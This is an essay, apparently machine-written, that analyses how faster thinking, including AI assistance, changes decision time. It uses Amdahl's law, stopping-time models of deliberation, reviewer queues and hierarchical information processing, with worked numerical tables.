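# Does faster thinking produce faster decisions? Limits set by checking, coordination and institutions

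## What decision speed is, and what a partial speed-up can do to it

Decision speed is how quickly a person or an organisation gets from an event that calls for a decision to a commitment others can act on. The time between the two is the decision time, which may be a second for a driver. Hickson (1986), in *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision*, reported that 150 strategic decisions in large organisations usually took about twelve months, with a range of one month to four years.

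AI systems have sharply shortened one part of that interval, since they can read the documents, compare the options and write up a recommendation in minutes. Somebody still has to check the recommendation, win agreement for it and get permission to act. How much faster the whole decision becomes depends largely on those steps, which may or may not speed up too.

### The stages of a decision

In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, the management researchers Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt (1976) defined a decision as "a specific commitment to action" and the decision process as everything from the stimulus to that commitment. By this definition, a chief executive who has privately made up her mind has not yet decided, because nobody else can act on her choice.

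The time a decision takes divides roughly into gathering information, deliberating, checking, agreeing and authorising. Gathering and deliberating are mostly thinking, so a cognitive speed-up (the factor by which the same reasoning becomes faster) shortens them directly. It does not shorten the wait for information that a laboratory or a customer has to supply.

The later stages involve other kinds of work. Verification means confirming that a proposed answer or action is right before relying on it, as when a diner adds up the bill before paying. Coordination means sharing information and reaching agreement among the people or systems that must act or consent, as when five friends trade messages until they find an evening that suits them all. An institutional limit is a delay that a rule or procedure imposes. In many countries, for example, a couple must give official notice weeks before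 they can marry, however sure they are.

Checking and authorising are easy to confuse because the same manager often does both. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) separates them, arguing that even if an AI system could check its own output perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. A perfect automatic check could therefore reduce checking time to almost nothing without shortening the time authorising takes.

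Real decisions are messier than a sequence of stages. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon described three phases: finding the problem, designing options and choosing. Mintzberg's group later added authorisation and the interruptions that disrupt the process. Mintzberg himself then criticised this line of work in *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995), which objected that many decisions "cannot easily be pinned down, in time or in place", and compared tracing a decision to its origin with tracing a wave back into the ocean.

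That objection matters in practice because the choice of starting point changes the result. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, measured decision time from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting or seeking information. By that measure, a firm that ignores a rival's product for three months and then takes two months to settle its response has made a two-month decision. Leaving out the idle months makes thinking look like a larger share of the total time than it was. Decision time can still be divided into stages when a process loops back through them, provided that "thinking" includes all the time spent thinking, whenever it occurred.

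### Faster, more, or better

Decision time is a latency, the time one item takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of items a process finishes in a given period, and it can rise even as each item takes longer. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses laundry as an example. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. Someone who finishes each load before starting the next needs 90 minutes per load and completes one load every 90 minutes. Someone who starts a new wash whenever the dryer starts completes a load every 60 minutes, but each load now takes 120 minutes because it sits in the washer until the dryer is free. The dryer is the bottleneck, the stage whose capacity limits the whole process.

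Computer hardware has shown the same split between throughput and latency for decades. Patterson (2004), in *Latency Lags Bandwith*, compared successive generations of processors, memory, networks and disks, and found that throughput had improved by at least the square of the improvement in latency. In processors and networks, throughput improved 1,000 to 2,000 times while latency improved 20 to 40 times. Decisions may not follow the same rule, but the number of reports, applications or code changes an office completes per week measures throughput, and it can rise while applicants wait as long as before.

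Faster thinking can also produce a better decision in the same time, rather than a faster one. Someone who can reason ten times faster may decide sooner, or may consider ten times as many options and finish on the same day as before. Decision time doesn't measure the gain in the second case.

Elapsed time can also mislead in the opposite direction, when people save time by dropping a step. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of how people use generative AI at hackathons (short, intense programming events), found that checking competes with building and presenting for the same few hours and seems to be among the steps participants are most likely to cut. To guard against this in hardware design, Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, proposes measuring the time until a change passes an acceptance standard set in advance. Wang adds that this time alone is not enough to rank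 two ways of working if they accept different levels of assurance.

### Amdahl's law

The standard result on partial speed-ups comes from computing. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the view that big advances would have to come from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical production runs were "data management housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this work but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave 20% of the original job, so the whole job could run at most five times faster, however many processors shared the rest. Cutting it to a third would raise that limit to about seven and a half times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. The formula now called Amdahl's law came later.

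For a decision, let *T* be the original decision time, *f* the share of it that goes on thinking, and *s* the cognitive speed-up. If nothing else changes:

New time = (1 − *f*) × *T* + *f* × *T* / *s*

Speed-up of the decision = *T* / new time = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

As *s* grows, the term *f* / *s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *f*) without ever passing it.

A hypothetical decision takes 30 days: 6 of thinking, 9 of checking, 10 of coordination and 5 of required notice before a vote. If thinking becomes ten times faster, its 6 days shrink to 0.6 and the decision takes 24.6 days, which is 1.22 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would bring the total to 24 days, or 1.25 times faster, so the tenfold speed-up already provides nearly all of the possible gain.

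The one-fifth share is only an illustration. Wang also uses it, for hardware design, and warns that it is not an estimate of real projects. Atlassian suggests that individual work takes up roughly half the time at a small startup and closer to a tenth at a heavily regulated enterprise. Those shares would cap the overall speed-up at 2 times and 1.11 times. The figures are rough, and Atlassian has an interest in the other part of the work because it sells software for managing teamwork, but a range that wide is believable.

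In some processes, the first answer takes up a much smaller share of the total time. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model turns an operator's request into candidate strategies and a simulation tests them. The first response that an operator could review came after 13 seconds on average, and the full test process took 608 seconds. An instant first response would have shortened the process by about 2%, not counting the time an operator needs to decide whether to adopt the strategy.

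### Pass-through

Pass-through provides a common measure for comparing speed-ups of different sizes, such as a twofold speed-up in one setting and a hundredfold speed-up in another. It is the logarithm of the decision's speed-up divided by the logarithm of the cognitive speed-up. Logarithms are useful here because they turn multiplication into addition, so two doublings count as twice one doubling. A pass-through of one means that the decision sped up by the same factor as the thinking. Zero means that the decision got no faster, and a negative value means that it got slower. Economists use "pass-through" for the part of a cost change that reaches the price, but the version used here is not a standard measure in research on decisions.

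In the 30-day case, the pass-through is log₁₀(1.22) / log₁₀(10), or about 0.09. A pass-through figure means little without the cognitive speed-up that produced it, because pass-through falls as the speed-up grows. For a very small speed-up, it is close to 0.2, the share of the time spent thinking. It falls to 0.15 when thinking speed doubles and to 0.05 when thinking becomes a hundred times faster.

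### Where the formula can fail

Amdahl's formula describes a process with fixed stages that follow one another, a fixed amount of thinking, and no queues. Real decisions break all of these conditions, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

Start with the stages. AI may speed up checking and agreement as well as thinking, and the formula extends easily to that case. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general version: divide each stage's share of the original time by that stage's own speed-up, add up the results, and take one over the sum. A stage that gets slower has a speed-up below one. Applied to the 30-day decision, with thinking ten times faster in each row after the first:

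| What else changes | Thinking | Checking | Coordination | Notice | Total days | Speed-up | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 1 | – |
| Nothing else | 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 24.6 | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| Checking 3 times faster, coordination 2 times | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13.6 | 2.21 | 0.34 |
| Checking and coordination 10 times faster | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 4 | 0.60 |
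| Checking takes twice as long | 0.6 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 33.6 | 0.89 | −0.05 |

In the fourth row, the notice period takes up two-thirds of the shortened decision, compared with a sixth of the original. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) similarly points out that clinical trials would still take years even if a model could design the perfect drug candidate in seconds.

Checking can be quick when a machine can run the test. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) found that, in a system that answers questions about videos, automatically checking each claim cost about a quarter as much as drafting it. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, describes an AI agent at the software company Electric that carried one change through 67 files in 20 to 30 minutes. An existing suite of automated tests did most of the checking, and Mathews spent a few minutes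 on review. Liang expects checking to shrink wherever such tests or formal proofs exist, but to stay roughly proportional to the size of the task in strategy, design and writing, where a person has to judge.

Checking can also take more time. In the mathematical work behind *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), AI models helped produce a correct result, but people took longer to review the argument than it had taken to produce, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) similarly reports, second-hand, that doctors with AI-written clinical notes spent more time on records after hours than before. The length of an output doesn't predict how much work it will cause. A brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, as *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, while a long summary of familiar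 material may be easy to assess.

The speed-up also depends on whether stages run one after another or at the same time. If the team in the 30-day example did its checking and coordination in parallel, these stages would take 10 days instead of 19. The whole decision would then take 21 days, thinking would be a larger share of it, and making thinking ten times faster would speed up the decision by a factor of 1.35. Fixed dates can remove this gain, because a board that meets on day 30 will decide that day even if the proposal was ready five days earlier.

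The amount of thinking rarely stays fixed either. If people use a tenfold speed-up to do ten times as much reasoning, the 6 days remain 6 days and the pass-through is zero, although the decision may be better. How long to think is a choice with its own theory. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) describes a similar pattern in computing, where some stages of a workload reach a limit while others keep absorbing extra computing power. Mathews sees a repeating cycle in software teams, in which tests and written specifications reduce the share of work that needs a human until the team takes on a harder project and the share climbs again. Sometimes the amount of thinking falls instead, because a better first proposal needs fewer rounds of revision.

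The formula describes a single decision with no others in progress, so it leaves out queues. When several fast thinkers send proposals to one reviewer, the proposals wait in line. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) uses the term "consumption bottleneck" for the gap between how fast AI produces output and how fast a team can evaluate it. AI could also shorten the queue by handling the routine cases.

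### Three possible answers

Decisions might speed up in proportion to thinking, but only if checking, agreement and authorisation accelerate about as much as thinking does, or already took almost none of the time. They might speed up only to a ceiling, as in Amdahl's formula, so that an early doubling of thinking speed brings a modest gain and a later tenfold increase brings hardly any. Or they might slow down. In the 30-day example, tenfold faster thinking saves 5.4 days, so any side effect that adds more than 5.4 days of checking, argument or waiting delays the decision overall.

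When thinking speeds up only a little, a decision whose speed will eventually hit a limit can look like one that speeds up in proportion. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the decision time, doubling thinking speed gives a pass-through of 0.86, which an observer could easily mistake for a proportional gain. Making thinking a hundred times faster gives a pass-through of 0.48.

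## Models of one decision-maker: how long to think when thinking gets faster

Amdahl's formula treats the amount of thinking as fixed, but people who can reason faster must also choose how much reasoning to do. Economists and computer scientists usually study that choice by modeling a single decider who needs nobody's agreement or permission. Deliberation takes up nearly all of the decision time in such a model, so if thinking becomes ten times faster but the decision does not, the main reason is that the decider chose to think more.

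### The cost of thinking

Under textbook decision theory, people should pick the option with the highest expected value, but the theory leaves out the work of finding that option. The British statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for choosing well when the time and effort of thinking are also taken into account. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked through the case of a doctor choosing a treatment when every delay harms the patient. Two years later the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of computation as an action, worth taking only if the expected improvement in the final choice is greater than the loss from the delay.

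*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a person who is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" wins $1. Without a computer, many people would pass on all but the easy numbers.

The example shows why faster thinking need not mean a faster decision. Someone who would need a week to test the number passes at once, but someone who could test it in ten minutes will probably do so. The faster thinker then decides later, for a much better reward.

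### Where to stop

The standard model comes from *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990). The decision-maker has a method that can produce a usable answer at any moment and keeps improving it, but by less and less as time goes on. Each second of delay causes the same loss, *c*. The decision-maker should keep thinking as long as the next second adds more than *c* to the value of the answer, and stop when it adds exactly *c*.

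In their main example, the value of the answer approaches that of a perfect answer (set at 1) exponentially:

Value after *t* seconds = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

Net value = 1 − e^(−*kt*) − *ct*

The constant *k* measures how quickly thinking closes the gap to perfection. The slope of the value curve is *k* e^(−*kt*). Setting it equal to *c* gives the best stopping time:

*t** = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

If *k* is smaller than *c*, even the first moment of thought costs more than it adds, and the decider should act immediately.

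With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, Horvitz and Breese find that the decider should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second of delay loses twice as much value, the best time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. They also include the hundredth of a second it takes to work out when to stop, which lengthens every decision slightly but doesn't change how long to spend on the problem itself.

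They vary the cost of delay and leave the speed of thinking alone. Their formula can handle speed too, because thinking *s* times faster simply multiplies *k* by *s*. With *c* kept at 0.04, it gives these results:

| *k* | Best thinking time (seconds) | Value of the answer | Net value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 9.16 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
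| 10 | 0.55 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The odd step is from the first row to the second, where thinking gets twice as fast but the decider thinks for more than twice as long, a pass-through of −1.04. At *k* = 0.05, thought starts out adding value at 0.05 per second, barely more than the 0.04 per second subtracted for thinking time, so the decider soon stops. At *k* = 0.1, it starts out adding 0.1 per second, so it makes sense to think for much longer.

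The best time keeps rising until *k* = e × *c*, about 0.109 here, where it peaks at 9.2 seconds. At that point the decider stops with 63% of the value of a perfect answer. Under exponential returns, then, a modest speed-up will make people who now stop well short of 63% deliberate longer, and people who now get past 63% decide sooner.

After the peak, pass-through rises. Increasing *k* from 0.1 to 1 makes the decision 2.8 times faster, a pass-through of 0.45, and increasing it from 1 to 10 makes the decision another 5.8 times faster, a pass-through of 0.77. Unlike in Amdahl's formula, each further tenfold increase speeds up the decision by a larger factor than the one before, because a decision-maker who is already close to a perfect answer has little to gain from extra thought.

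When thinking gets faster, a decider can lose value by cutting thinking time too little or too much. Suppose thinking speeds up from *k* = 0.1 to *k* = 1. Stopping at the best time, 3.22 seconds, gives a net value of 0.83. Keeping the old time of 9.16 seconds gives 0.63. Cutting it tenfold to match the speed-up, to 0.92 seconds, gives 0.56, which is worse than not cutting it at all.

### When returns fade more slowly

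Exponential returns run out quickly. Horvitz and Breese also use a curve with a much longer tail, on which the value of the answer after *t* seconds is 1 − 1/(*k* *t*^*a*). On this curve, doubling the thinking time divides the remaining gap by 2^*a*. The gap halves if *a* is 1, and shrinks by about 29% if *a* is 0.5. (The curve makes no sense for very short times, where the value falls below zero, so it only describes deciders who have got past their first rough answer.)

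The effect of faster thinking again follows from their formula, although they don't derive it themselves. If thinking runs *s* times faster, *t* seconds do the work that used to take *s* × *t* seconds:

Value = 1 − 1 / (*k* (*st*)^*a*)

Setting the slope equal to the cost of delay:

*a* / (*k* *s*^*a* *t*^(*a*+1)) = *c*

*t** = (*a* / (*k* *c* *s*^*a*))^(1/(*a*+1))

If only *s* changes, decision time is proportional to *s*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)), so pass-through is *a*/(*a*+1) however large the speed-up. With *a* = 1, pass-through is a half, and thinking ten times faster makes decisions 3.2 times faster. With *a* = 0.5, it is a third, and decisions are 2.2 times faster. The rest of the speed-up goes into extra thought, with 3.2 times as much reasoning per decision when *a* = 1 and 4.6 times as much when *a* = 0.5.

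At the best stopping point, the remaining gap in the answer equals *ct**/*a*, so faster thinking shrinks the gap and the delay by the same factor. With *a* = 1, thinking ten times faster cuts both to about a third.

I expect few people could say what their own *a* is, but researchers have measured the returns to longer reasoning in AI systems. The shape of the returns curve matters much more than the system's speed.

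By the same reasoning, the 30-day decision takes a little longer than Amdahl's formula gives. With *a* = 1, tenfold faster thinking cuts the six days of deliberation to 1.9 days rather than 0.6. The whole decision then takes 25.9 days instead of 24.6, a speedup of 1.16 times rather than 1.22. The other stages don't affect how long to think, provided a day of delay does the same harm whenever it falls.

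### Deadlines and fixed standards

Many decisions have a deadline rather than a loss that grows steadily with delay. Halpern and Pass model a hard deadline as a penalty that applies only after about a million steps of computation and wipes out the whole prize. The decider has no reason to stop before the deadline, so faster thinking improves the answer but leaves the decision time unchanged, and the pass-through is zero. With exponential returns and a ten-second deadline, thinking ten times faster raises the value of the answer from 0.63 to 0.99995.

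If delay also reduces the payoff before the deadline, a fast thinker may finish early. With *c* = 0.04 and a five-second deadline, the decider with *k* = 0.1 would do best with 9.16 seconds but has only five. At *k* = 1 the best time is 3.22 seconds, so the deadline no longer matters.

A fixed standard has the opposite effect. Horvitz and Breese describe "goal-directed" computation, which aims to reach a set quality in the least time. With exponential returns, reaching 90% of the full value takes 23 seconds at *k* = 0.1 and 2.3 seconds at *k* = 1. Decision time falls in exact proportion to thinking time, so the pass-through is one.

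The same person with the same tenfold speed-up can therefore show a pass-through of 1 if told to stop when the decision is good enough, 0.45 if told to stop when more thinking is no longer worth the delay, or 0 if told to have it ready by Friday. A measurement of how much AI speeds up decisions is hard to interpret without a record of the stopping rule.

A steadily rising cost of delay is an intermediate case between a constant cost and a deadline. If total delay cost grows as *t*^*b*, the inverse-power derivation gives a pass-through of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 1, pass-through is a half when the cost is linear (*b* = 1) and a third when it grows with the square of the delay (*b* = 2). As *b* increases, the cost becomes more like a deadline and pass-through approaches zero.

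Horvitz and Breese were mainly interested in how much time to spend planning the work before doing it. In their model, planning raises *k*. Suppose *k* starts at 0.1, each second of planning adds 0.05 to it, and the goal is 90% of the full value. The quickest route is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 of execution, or 11.6 seconds in total. If execution becomes ten times faster and planning does not, the best planning time falls to 0.15 seconds and the total to 2.3 seconds. Planning now saves almost no time because execution is already so fast. The decision is about five times faster, a pass-through of 0.70.

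### Deciding from noisy evidence

Unlike in the models so far, thinking often doesn't improve the answer smoothly. A person choosing between two flats may lean one way, then the other, then back again. Sequential sampling models describe this kind of deliberation. They go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who asked in the 1940s when an investigator should stop collecting data.

The best-known version is the drift-diffusion model, in which a running tally starts at zero. Each moment of thought pushes the tally up if it favours the left option and down if it favours the right one. The pushes are noisy but on average favour the better option, and the drift is how strongly they do so. The person chooses left when the tally reaches an upper boundary and right when it reaches a lower one. Setting the boundaries further apart leads to fewer mistakes but slower decisions.

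In many laboratory experiments, slow decisions are less accurate than quick ones. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) explains why. In the classic model, people know how much better the better option is and only have to find out which one it is. The best boundaries for stopping then stay fixed, and quick and slow choices are equally accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues drop the assumption that people know the size of the difference. If the tally of evidence is still near zero after a long time, the person concludes that the two options are probably about equally good and that more thought isn't worth much. The best boundaries therefore move closer together over time, and late choices rest on weaker evidence.

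Two selection effects tend to make quick choices more accurate than slow ones. Within a single problem, a run of clear evidence ends deliberation early and usually favors the right choice. Across problems, the easy ones tend to produce clear evidence, so they are over-represented among quick choices. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that together these effects outweigh the benefit of having more information later, as long as the person starts with accurate beliefs about the kind of problem they face.

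Quick choices do well because people who were free to keep thinking didn't need to, so their success is not a reason to hurry. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) point out in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* that if an experimenter stops people at arbitrary moments, those with more time should choose better. They cite experiments in which slower choices became more accurate than faster ones once participants had an incentive to be fast.

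The model also implies that pass-through can't exceed one, provided the penalty per unit of delay is constant and the decider stops at the best moment. Thinking ten times faster is equivalent to cutting that penalty to a tenth and then running the whole process ten times faster. Fudenberg and colleagues show that people deliberate longer when the penalty is smaller, so some of the speed-up always goes into gathering more evidence.

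Faster thinking can also make decisions slower. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, studies how long people should deliberate as evidence gets clearer, and finds that average decision time first rises and then falls. People guess when a problem is nearly hopeless, because there is little point in trying, and they see the answer at once when it is very easy, so they deliberate longest on problems in between. More able people should therefore be slower on hard problems and faster on simple ones. Gonçalves notes that students who hand in an exam early tend to have done either much better or much worse than the rest.

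The table shows what happens when evidence arrives ten times faster. It covers the simplest case, in which both options are equally likely to be right and both mistakes are equally bad. The figures come from solving the equations in Gonçalves's paper before and after the speed-up; the paper itself does not report them.

| Confidence at stopping, before | Confidence at stopping, after | Average decision time | Pass-through |
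|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 2.5 times as long | −0.41 |
| 70% | 97% | 7% shorter | 0.03 |
| 95% | 99.6% | about a fifth as long | 0.69 |

Decision time is longest when the decider stops at about 87% confidence, however harmful delay is. So people who now act on a hunch have the most to gain from faster thinking, but they will gain better decisions. People who already wait until they are nearly sure will mostly save time.

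### One sample or many

For small, frequent decisions, it may be best to think very little. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) models a person who decides by imagining possible outcomes. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic once, or several times, and take the route that is faster in more of the imagined outcomes. Each imagined outcome is a sample, and it takes time that could be spent on the next decision.

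Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first sample. If the true odds are equally likely to take any value, a guess without any samples is right half the time. Vul and colleagues' formula gives 67% accuracy with one sample and 70% with three, and even unlimited sampling would reach only 75%. Extra samples help most when the odds are around 70 to 30. They can't help at even odds, and at very lopsided odds a single sample is usually enough to find the right answer.

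The best number of samples depends on how long each one takes compared with acting on the decision. Vul and colleagues find that when the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as sampling, it is best to guess. The result also holds when people can stop sampling once one option is far enough ahead, instead of fixing the number beforehand.

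When samples take less time, it is better to take more of them. Suppose each sample, an imagined outcome, takes one second and acting takes five. The best policy is to take one sample, for six seconds in all. If imagining becomes ten times faster, the same formula recommends seven samples, which take 0.7 seconds. Each decision now lasts 5.7 seconds, so it is only 5% faster, and accuracy rises from 67% to 72%. The speedup is small because acting took most of the time and is no faster, as in Amdahl's law, and because the decider uses most of the time saved on imagining to take more samples.

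Some evidence suggests that people do adjust in this way. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. The more money depended on choosing well, the more samples participants seemed to use, with a correlation of 0.61. This supports the idea but doesn't settle it, because the studies differed in many other respects and Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from participants' choices.

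### Thinking or trying

People can often try something instead of thinking. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study an entrepreneur who has to solve a problem before a deadline and starts with an idea that may be fundamentally flawed. She can work on that idea, which will eventually succeed if it is sound but never if it isn't, or look for a more dependable alternative, which she would still have to turn into a solution.

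If she has enough time and enough faith in her idea, her best plan is to try, then think, then try again. Early failures make her doubt the idea, so she starts looking for an alternative. If she still hasn't found one when too little time is left to put it into practice, she goes back to the original idea for what Carnehl and Schneider call a "Hail Mary". The pattern depends on having a deadline, a cost of effort and a second step after the thinking. If any one of these is missing, she switches at most once.

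Starting with the untested idea lowers her overall chance of success. Carnehl and Schneider prove that, in a simple version of the model, doing all her thinking first would raise it. She still tries the idea first because an early success would save her a lot of work. A longer deadline can lead her to spend more time trying the idea before she stops to think, while a tighter one can push her to think earlier.

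In their model, faster thinking can also change the order of work. With the parameter values from their figures but no deadline, the entrepreneur gives her idea a 75% chance of being sound, and trying it first is worthwhile if that chance is above 67%. She therefore tries it for about half a unit of time before she starts to think, and reaches a solution in 1.97 units on average. If thinking becomes ten times faster, she should skip the trial, and the average falls to 1.1 units, compared with 1.29 if she had kept the old order. A speed-up of about 30% is enough to make thinking first the better plan.

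The whole process is 1.8 times faster, for a pass-through of 0.25. Almost all the remaining time is spent putting the alternative into practice, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. The calculation also overstates the speedup by treating the search for an alternative as pure thought. Carnehl and Schneider's own example is customer research, and faster thinking doesn't make customers reply sooner.

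### How far the assumptions hold

These models assume that people know roughly what they will gain from thinking longer. Someone who has just started using a much faster AI system may well not know this. Gonçalves (2026), in a later version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, shows that the rise and fall in decision time appears only if people can see how hard a problem is beforehand and adjust their stopping rule. If they keep the old rule, clearer evidence always makes them decide faster. A person who doesn't notice the speed-up and keeps stopping at the same level of confidence will decide ten times sooner but no better. Pass-through might therefore start near one and fall as people learn what the new tool can do.

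Smoothly diminishing returns to thinking are also an assumption, and some problems don't have them. Halpern and Pass describe a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits. Trying half the combinations may leave you with nothing, whereas learning the first 20 digits cuts the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. In problems like this, the search isn't worth starting below a certain speed, and above it the decider should be prepared to finish it, so a small speed-up can turn an instant "no" into a long search.

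Assuming a constant cost of delay is convenient but often wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the cost can vary freely over time, some cost pattern will make any stopping boundary look optimal, so records of when people stop can't by themselves show that they stopped at the right moment. Faster thinking may also change the cost. If competitors speed up too, each day of delay could do more harm, which would favour earlier decisions. In the exponential example, fast thinkers have less reason to react to urgency, because doubling the cost of delay cuts the best thinking time by three-quarters at *k* = 0.1 but only by about a fifth at *k* = 1.

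Halpern and Pass consider people who must spend a little effort to take in each new piece of evidence, and who rationally ignore the rest once they are confident enough. Two people who start with slightly different views can then be given the same file and reach opposite conclusions, because one stopped reading before the evidence began to favor the other side. If reading took less effort, both would keep reading for longer, so their decisions would be slower than their reading speed alone would suggest.

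Finally, these models assume that the decision-maker can stop thinking and act at any moment. Chess players can nearly do this, within the limits of their clocks, which is why *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) could use their moves to test this kind of theory. The assumption doesn't hold for a manager whose analysis has to wait for a committee's next meeting.

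## Models of organisations: checking, queues and chains of command

In an organisation, a person who finishes an analysis usually hands it to a colleague, who checks it, combines it with other people's work or approves it. That colleague has limited hours and other things to read. In models that include this colleague, faster thinking by some people can slow everybody's decisions.

### A queue for one reviewer

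A reviewer can handle ten proposals a week, or two per working day. Proposals arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a proposal's arrival to the end of its review, in weeks, is:

Time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When arrivals rise from seven to nine a week, the time a proposal spends in review, most of it waiting, rises from a third of a week to a whole week.

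Suppose seven analysts write the proposals and each needs a week per proposal. Then their thinking speeds up, and they use the gain to write more:

| Proposals per week | Thinking speed-up | Thinking (weeks) | Review (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | – |
| 9 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| 9.5 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 2 | 2.74 | −2.35 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.70 | grows without limit | – | – |

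In the second row the office decides 29% more proposals each week, but each one takes a third longer. The total time is lowest at about 7.3 proposals a week, so the analysts were already close to the point where extra output slows every decision. If they had kept writing seven a week and finished each one sooner, the same speed-up would have cut the total time to 1.11 weeks, a pass-through of 0.73.

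The reviewer can prevent the delay with a smaller speedup than the analysts'. Review takes a third of a week whenever capacity exceeds arrivals by three proposals a week. If the analysts wrote 70 proposals a week, ten times as many as before, the reviewer would need to be able to handle 73, which is 7.3 times the old capacity.

Resubmitted proposals also take up the reviewer's time. If the reviewer returns one in five and analysts resubmit them at once, seven new proposals a week require 8.75 reviews, and the average proposal spends a week in review instead of the third of a week it would spend if none were returned. Halving the share of returns cuts the average to half a week. So analysts can shorten the queue by using their extra speed to write better drafts, but they lengthen it if they use that speed to write more drafts.

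Waits in real queues are often shorter than in this one. If every review took exactly the same time, the waiting time would halve, although the limit would still be ten arrivals a week. The formula also gives long-run averages, and at nine arrivals a week the queue takes several months to settle at its new length, so a four-week trial of a new AI tool would understate the slowdown.

### Combining reports

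Organisations also have to combine what many people know. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and asked how a firm should arrange them to get an answer with the fewest managers and the least delay.

Take 1,024 investment projects, from which the firm wants the best. A manager needs one step to read a report and compare it with the best so far. One manager working alone needs 1,024 steps. With 32 managers, each reads 32 reports and keeps one, which takes 32 steps. Half of them then pass their favourite to the other half, who compare it with their own, leaving 16 candidates after one more step, then eight, four, two and one. The total is 37 steps. For *N* reports and *P* managers, where *P* is a power of two, Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the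 time for Radner's arrangement as:

Steps = *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

They add the possibility of mistakes. The last column below applies their formula to managers who pick the worse of two projects one time in ten.

| Managers | Steps | Chance of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 131 | 5% |
| 32 | 37 | 16% |
| 512 | 11 | 35% |

In this model, adding managers makes the choice both faster and better. A lone manager who meets the best project early has to prefer it hundreds of times in a row, while with 512 managers the best project has to win only ten comparisons. The result depends on the assumption that managers are as likely to err when two projects differ greatly as when they are nearly equal, which puts the lone manager at a disadvantage.

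Adding staff beyond 512 managers saves no time. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) points out that the time to combine *n* items grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, however many people help, because somebody has to combine the partial results.

The arrangement of managers matters as well as their number. If 32 managers all report to one boss who reads nothing else, the job takes 64 steps, because the boss waits 32 steps for their results and then needs another 32 to read them. In Radner's tree, everybody starts by reading raw reports, including the person at the top, who later takes results from managers of different ranks. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) quotes Radner as saying that AT&T called this practice "skip-level reporting", but that it did not seem to be widespread.

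### When each handover takes a day

If every manager in Radner's tree thinks ten times faster, the answer arrives in a tenth of the time, a pass-through of one. This is because the model assumes, as Cukrowski spells out, that managers send results to each other instantly, whereas in an office a result may sit in an inbox until the next morning.

To extend the model, suppose that reading one report takes an hour and each handover takes an eight-hour working day. The fastest tree then has 64 managers and takes 70 hours, with 22 spent on reading and 48 on six handovers. The table shows what happens when managers think faster, first if the firm keeps the same tree and then if it picks the best number of managers again.

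| Thinking speed | Hours with 64 managers | Pass-through | Best number of managers | Hours | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | 64 | 70 | – |
| 10 | 50.2 | 0.14 | 8 | 37.1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.08 | 1 | 10.2 | 0.42 |

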